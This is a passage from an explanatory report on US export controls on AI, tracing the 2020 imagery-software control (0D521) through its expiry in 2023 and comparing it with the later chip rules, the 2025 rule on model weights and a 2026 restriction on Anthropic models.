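Viski and colleagues (June 2020) were more doubtful about lists. They concluded that early attempts to use them to control AI were likely to be ineffective in most situations, especially when the motive was economic competition, and could make it harder to limit malicious use.

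Their main reason was that officials had traditionally begun with a weapon and worked backwards to the parts and software needed to make it, but with emerging technologies officials were starting from the technology and looking for a danger. The imagery rule fits this pattern less clearly than AI in general does, because its detailed description suggests that officials had a particular product, and perhaps a particular threat, in mind. BIS did not publish the threat, so outsiders could not check whether the description matched it.

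The study recommended more contact with developers and stronger enforcement of "catch-all" controls, which apply to items on no list. Kevin Wolf of Akin Gump and Emily Weinstein made a fuller case for these controls in a 2023 article for CSET. Catch-all rules from the early 1990s require an exporter to get a licence for any American product, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that someone will use it to develop, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles. Being aware that such use is highly probable counts as knowledge, and an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking. BIS can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence.

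Unlike list-based controls such as 0D521, related rules restrict what Americans do, wherever the software comes from. An American who helps a foreign weapons programme use an AI model can break the law even if the model is foreign or open source.

However, the weapons rules would probably not have covered the most obvious military use of the imagery software, because an army that trains a network to find tanks is not necessarily working on a missile or a nuclear bomb. In December 2022 Congress gave BIS wider authority over Americans' support for foreign military, security and intelligence services, which is better suited to such a case. Weinstein and Wolf suggested using this authority where officials cannot write clear technical thresholds for a list, the problem Aitel saw in the 2020 rule.

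Catch-all controls move much of the work from the government to the seller. They apply only if the seller knows about the military buyer or BIS has warned it, and a company with thousands of online customers may not know that one of them is buying for an army. Viski and colleagues acknowledged that the uncertainty can deter businesses and that violations are hard to prove in court, but they still preferred trusting exporters' judgement to adding a control with a larger effect on trade. That seems right for software with many peaceful buyers. A list works better when the software is rare and a single sale to the wrong customer would do serious harm, but BIS published no evidence that the imagery software met that description.

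### Later positions

Planet Labs (2025), which operates a large fleet of imaging satellites, asked the US government to keep export controls on the most advanced AI hardware and avoid controlling software and models. If the government did control software and models, Planet wanted it to exempt ordinary machine learning and "low-risk geospatial data analytics tools". The company argued that its pictures are not sharp enough to identify a person or read a number plate.

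That argument is good on privacy but weak on military use, because a military can find ships without seeing faces. In its own submission, Planet mentions customers who use its data to monitor military activity at sea. Planet did accept that some national security uses carry extra risk, and it asked for rules aimed at those harms instead of whole categories of software.

The argument from foreign alternatives came up again in June 2026, when BIS briefly restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's AI models. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards foreign products while loose ones let American technology reach rivals, and he saw neither as clearly better. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, were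 more confident that denying access fails. They noted that the Chinese company Z.ai released a freely downloadable model the day after the order. Z.ai must have trained that model before the restriction, so the release is evidence that buyers already had alternatives, but not that the control led anyone to build one.

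## How long did the control last, and what form did later AI export controls take?

The control lasted three years. BIS renewed it twice while the US government tried to persuade the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt it. They did not agree, and the control expired in January 2023. By then BIS had begun to control AI chips, and in 2025 it briefly planned to control the largest AI models too, using numerical thresholds in both cases.

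### The two extensions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported in *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) that the government had sent the Wassenaar Arrangement the proposal required to renew the control during 2020. The members did not consider it, because the pandemic kept them from formally convening that year. BIS extended the control to 6 January 2022 so that the government could try again.

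The Arrangement continued some of its work during the pandemic. BIS told Congress that members had made progress in 2020 on a systematic review of their control lists, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Planning New Emerging Tech Proposals, Still Reviewing Surveillance Controls* (2021). Reviewing existing entries remotely is presumably easier than negotiating a new one.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the control to 6 January 2023. It explained that the Arrangement's "limited deliberations in 2021" had not left enough time to discuss the American proposal.

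The pandemic is probably not the whole explanation for the second delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) records that the members agreed at their December 2021 meeting on four other controls on technologies that BIS classed as emerging or foundational. Two covered semiconductor materials, one covered an engine technology, and one covered software for designing chips with a new transistor structure, so the members had found time for at least one software proposal.

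BIS did not explain why the imagery proposal took longer, but the proposal's wording may have been one reason. A material such as gallium oxide is easy to identify, but American companies had spent two years asking what "rotational pattern" meant, and every member would have had to put that phrase into its own rules.

BIS filed each extension for publication on 5 January, one day before the control was due to lapse. A company planning a January delivery therefore could not be sure in December whether it would need a licence.

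### The three-year limit

The 2022 extension was the last that BIS could make under the ordinary procedure. A fourth year would have required a determination by the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, which BIS would have had to publish in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

Alan Estevez was Under Secretary in 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had its full leadership team for the first time since 2017, according to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022*. There is no sign that he made the determination.

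### How the control ended

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states on its *Emerging Technology Division* web page, which lists its controls on emerging technologies, that the government sought a multilateral control at Wassenaar but "did not obtain consensus", and that the temporary control "expired in January 2023". BIS also reported the expiry in its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

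The Arrangement decides by consensus, so any one of its 42 members can block a proposal. BIS has not said who objected to this one or why. Russia is a member and may have objected, but the breakdown in relations after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 did not prevent the members from agreeing on other changes that December. BIS's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) includes one of these, a new control on marine propulsion systems that use permanent magnets. An American ally could equally have objected because it found the proposal unclear or thought that similar software was already too common.

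In early 2025, the table in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave 6 January 2023 as the date on which the imagery software becomes EAR99, and its amendment history ended with the January 2022 extension. However, the table still listed the software with all four criteria, so without BIS's confirmation the regulation would be confusing, and an exporter who missed the date might have thought that the control was still in force.

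The same table lists an epoxy that hides sensitive components from X-ray and terahertz imaging. Its EAR99 date is 16 November 2016, more than eight years before that version of the table. BIS evidently leaves old rows in place, so an item's presence in the table does not show that its control is still in force.

There is good evidence that BIS did not move the software to a permanent entry under another number. When BIS adopted the Wassenaar decisions of 2021 and 2022, it listed the entries it was changing, and none of them replaces 0D521. The rule on the 2021 decisions revised three software entries, but not to cover imagery. BIS adjusted computer-performance thresholds in 4D001, deleted two unnecessary words from an item on air traffic control in 6D003, and added a hyphen in 7D003. The Emerging Technology Division's list contains no successor either.

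The expiry in January 2023 is therefore certain. The exact day, 6 January, comes from the table, and the lack of a replacement is inferred from BIS's later rules and lists.

After the control expired, a program that met all four criteria was classified as EAR99 unless another entry covered it. Its maker could send an update to a customer in Denmark, or show the source code to an engineer on a work visa, without a 0D521 licence.

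### How BIS classified the control afterwards

BIS now counts the software among the technologies it has controlled under Section 1758, contrary to Akin Gump's view in 2020. It is the only one controlled unilaterally. The other 46 are under multilateral controls, and 24 of them are individual chemicals that BIS added in a single rule.

BIS seems to have adopted this way of counting by January 2021. Export Compliance Daily reported that month that the outgoing administration had overseen controls on 37 emerging technologies. BIS's current list has 36 multilateral controls up to that date, so adding the imagery software would make 37. The count shows how BIS classifies the control, but not which process officials followed in 2020.

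### Licences and comments

BIS does not appear to have published licence figures for 0D521. It reported about 37,800 licence applications in total for 2020 and 37,943 for fiscal year 2023, which began in October 2022. The 2023 report gives separate figures for military items, spacecraft and firearms, but not for the imagery software.

Published figures therefore don't show whether BIS refused any sales. A low number of applications would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that few products met the four criteria or that companies had stopped offering them abroad.

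The Bureau of Industry and Security's general figures give some idea of the burden. In fiscal year 2023 it took an average of 38 days to process a licence application, approved 85 per cent, denied 2 per cent and returned the rest without a decision. Formal classification requests took an average of 201 days. If requests about the imagery software took as long, a company could have waited more than half a year to learn whether a one-year control applied to its product.

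BIS does not appear to have answered the public comments either. It discussed none of them in the two extension notices and left the wording of the four criteria unchanged. The terms SPIE and others had asked BIS to define were still undefined when the control expired.

In the second notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the extension "merely technical" and wrote that it did not alter anyone's rights or obligations. That is hard to accept, because the licence requirement would have ended that day without the extension. BIS had issued the 2020 rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once but which the agency can revise after reading comments. BIS did not issue a revised version.

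### The chip rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, three months before the software control expired, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced much larger controls on AI hardware. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which updated them a year later, divides the original measures into two sets. One covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and supercomputers. The other covered chipmaking equipment and the production of advanced chips.

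BIS was much more open about its reasons than it had been in 2020. It wrote that China wanted advanced chips and supercomputers for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

The new controls also had numerical limits, as Aitel had wanted for AI software. The main entry for chips, 3A090, originally applied to a chip that passed two tests:

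- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of each operation.

Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used to train AI models, could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its score was therefore 624 × 8 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so the entry covered it. An exporter could work this out from the chip's specifications, without asking officials what the entry meant.

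Nvidia designed a version for China, the A800, to fall outside the entry. It had the same processing score but a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate test and tested processing power instead, both in total and relative to the chip's area.

The numerical thresholds in the later chip controls removed the vagueness of the 2020 control but did not prevent evasion. A software company could have avoided the 2020 control by removing its product's graphical interface, and Nvidia avoided the first chip control by lowering one figure in the A800's specifications. BIS could see how the A800 had avoided the control and tighten the test, but it would have been much harder to write a better test for "matching the rotational pattern".

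The chip rules went beyond lists of controlled items. BIS also required licences for certain unlisted items if they were going to supercomputers or advanced chip factories in China, and it restricted the help that Americans, such as engineers, could give those factories.

BIS consulted allies but issued these controls unilaterally. Japan and the Netherlands, where other leading makers of chip equipment are based, introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. Flynn had advised in 2020 that controls on equipment should come before broad controls on chips, but BIS imposed both at once.

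According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), China's main chipmakers scaled back their development and production plans after the rules. This is the agency's assessment of its own policy, and it covers chipmaking rather than how much the rules slowed Chinese AI. BIS added that the chip rules were not explicitly Section 1758 controls, though its research under that section had helped prepare them.

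BIS loosened part of the policy in January 2026, when it began reviewing applications to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. It again used numerical limits to decide which chips qualified.

### The 2025 rule on chips and model weights

In January 2025 BIS issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to nearly the whole world and limited how much computing power most countries could buy. It also created an entry for AI models, ECCN 4E091.

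The entry covered model weights, the numbers that a neural network learns during training. Someone who has a model's weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer's help. BIS limited the entry to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations and excluded weights that a developer had published.

In 2020, 0D521 covered a tool for training networks but apparently not the detectors people made with it, whereas 4E091 would have covered a finished model but not the software used to train it. A network that finds tanks in satellite images would have been far too small to reach 4E091's limit.

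A developer can estimate the number of operations from its training records, so the limit was much clearer than the four criteria of 2020. But the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed limit.

The control on model weights was unilateral and worldwide, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allies and partners. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, so the control never operated in practice. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the countries placed in a lower tier.

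### AI models in 2026

In June 2026, BIS briefly restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Because this restriction applied only to specific models, it did not need a general definition like the one in 0D521 or a limit on training like the one in 4E091.

| Control | What it covered | Numerical limit? | Unilateral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0D521, 2020–2023 | Software for training networks to find objects in geospatial imagery | No | Yes |
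| Chip rules, from October 2022 | Advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, mainly for China | Yes, for chips | At first; Japan and the Netherlands later controlled equipment |
| 4E091, January 2025 | Unpublished weights of the largest AI models | Yes, 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Yes; BIS dropped it before compliance began |
| Restriction of June 2026 | Foreign access to two Anthropic models | No | Yes |

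In early December 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security still listed the expired imagery control as its only unilateral control under Section 1758. The list contained no entry for AI models or their weights. The same page reproduced the government's 2026 list of critical and emerging technologies, which includes "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy" among 14 fields. The 2026 list identifies national security priorities but does not require anyone to obtain an export licence.
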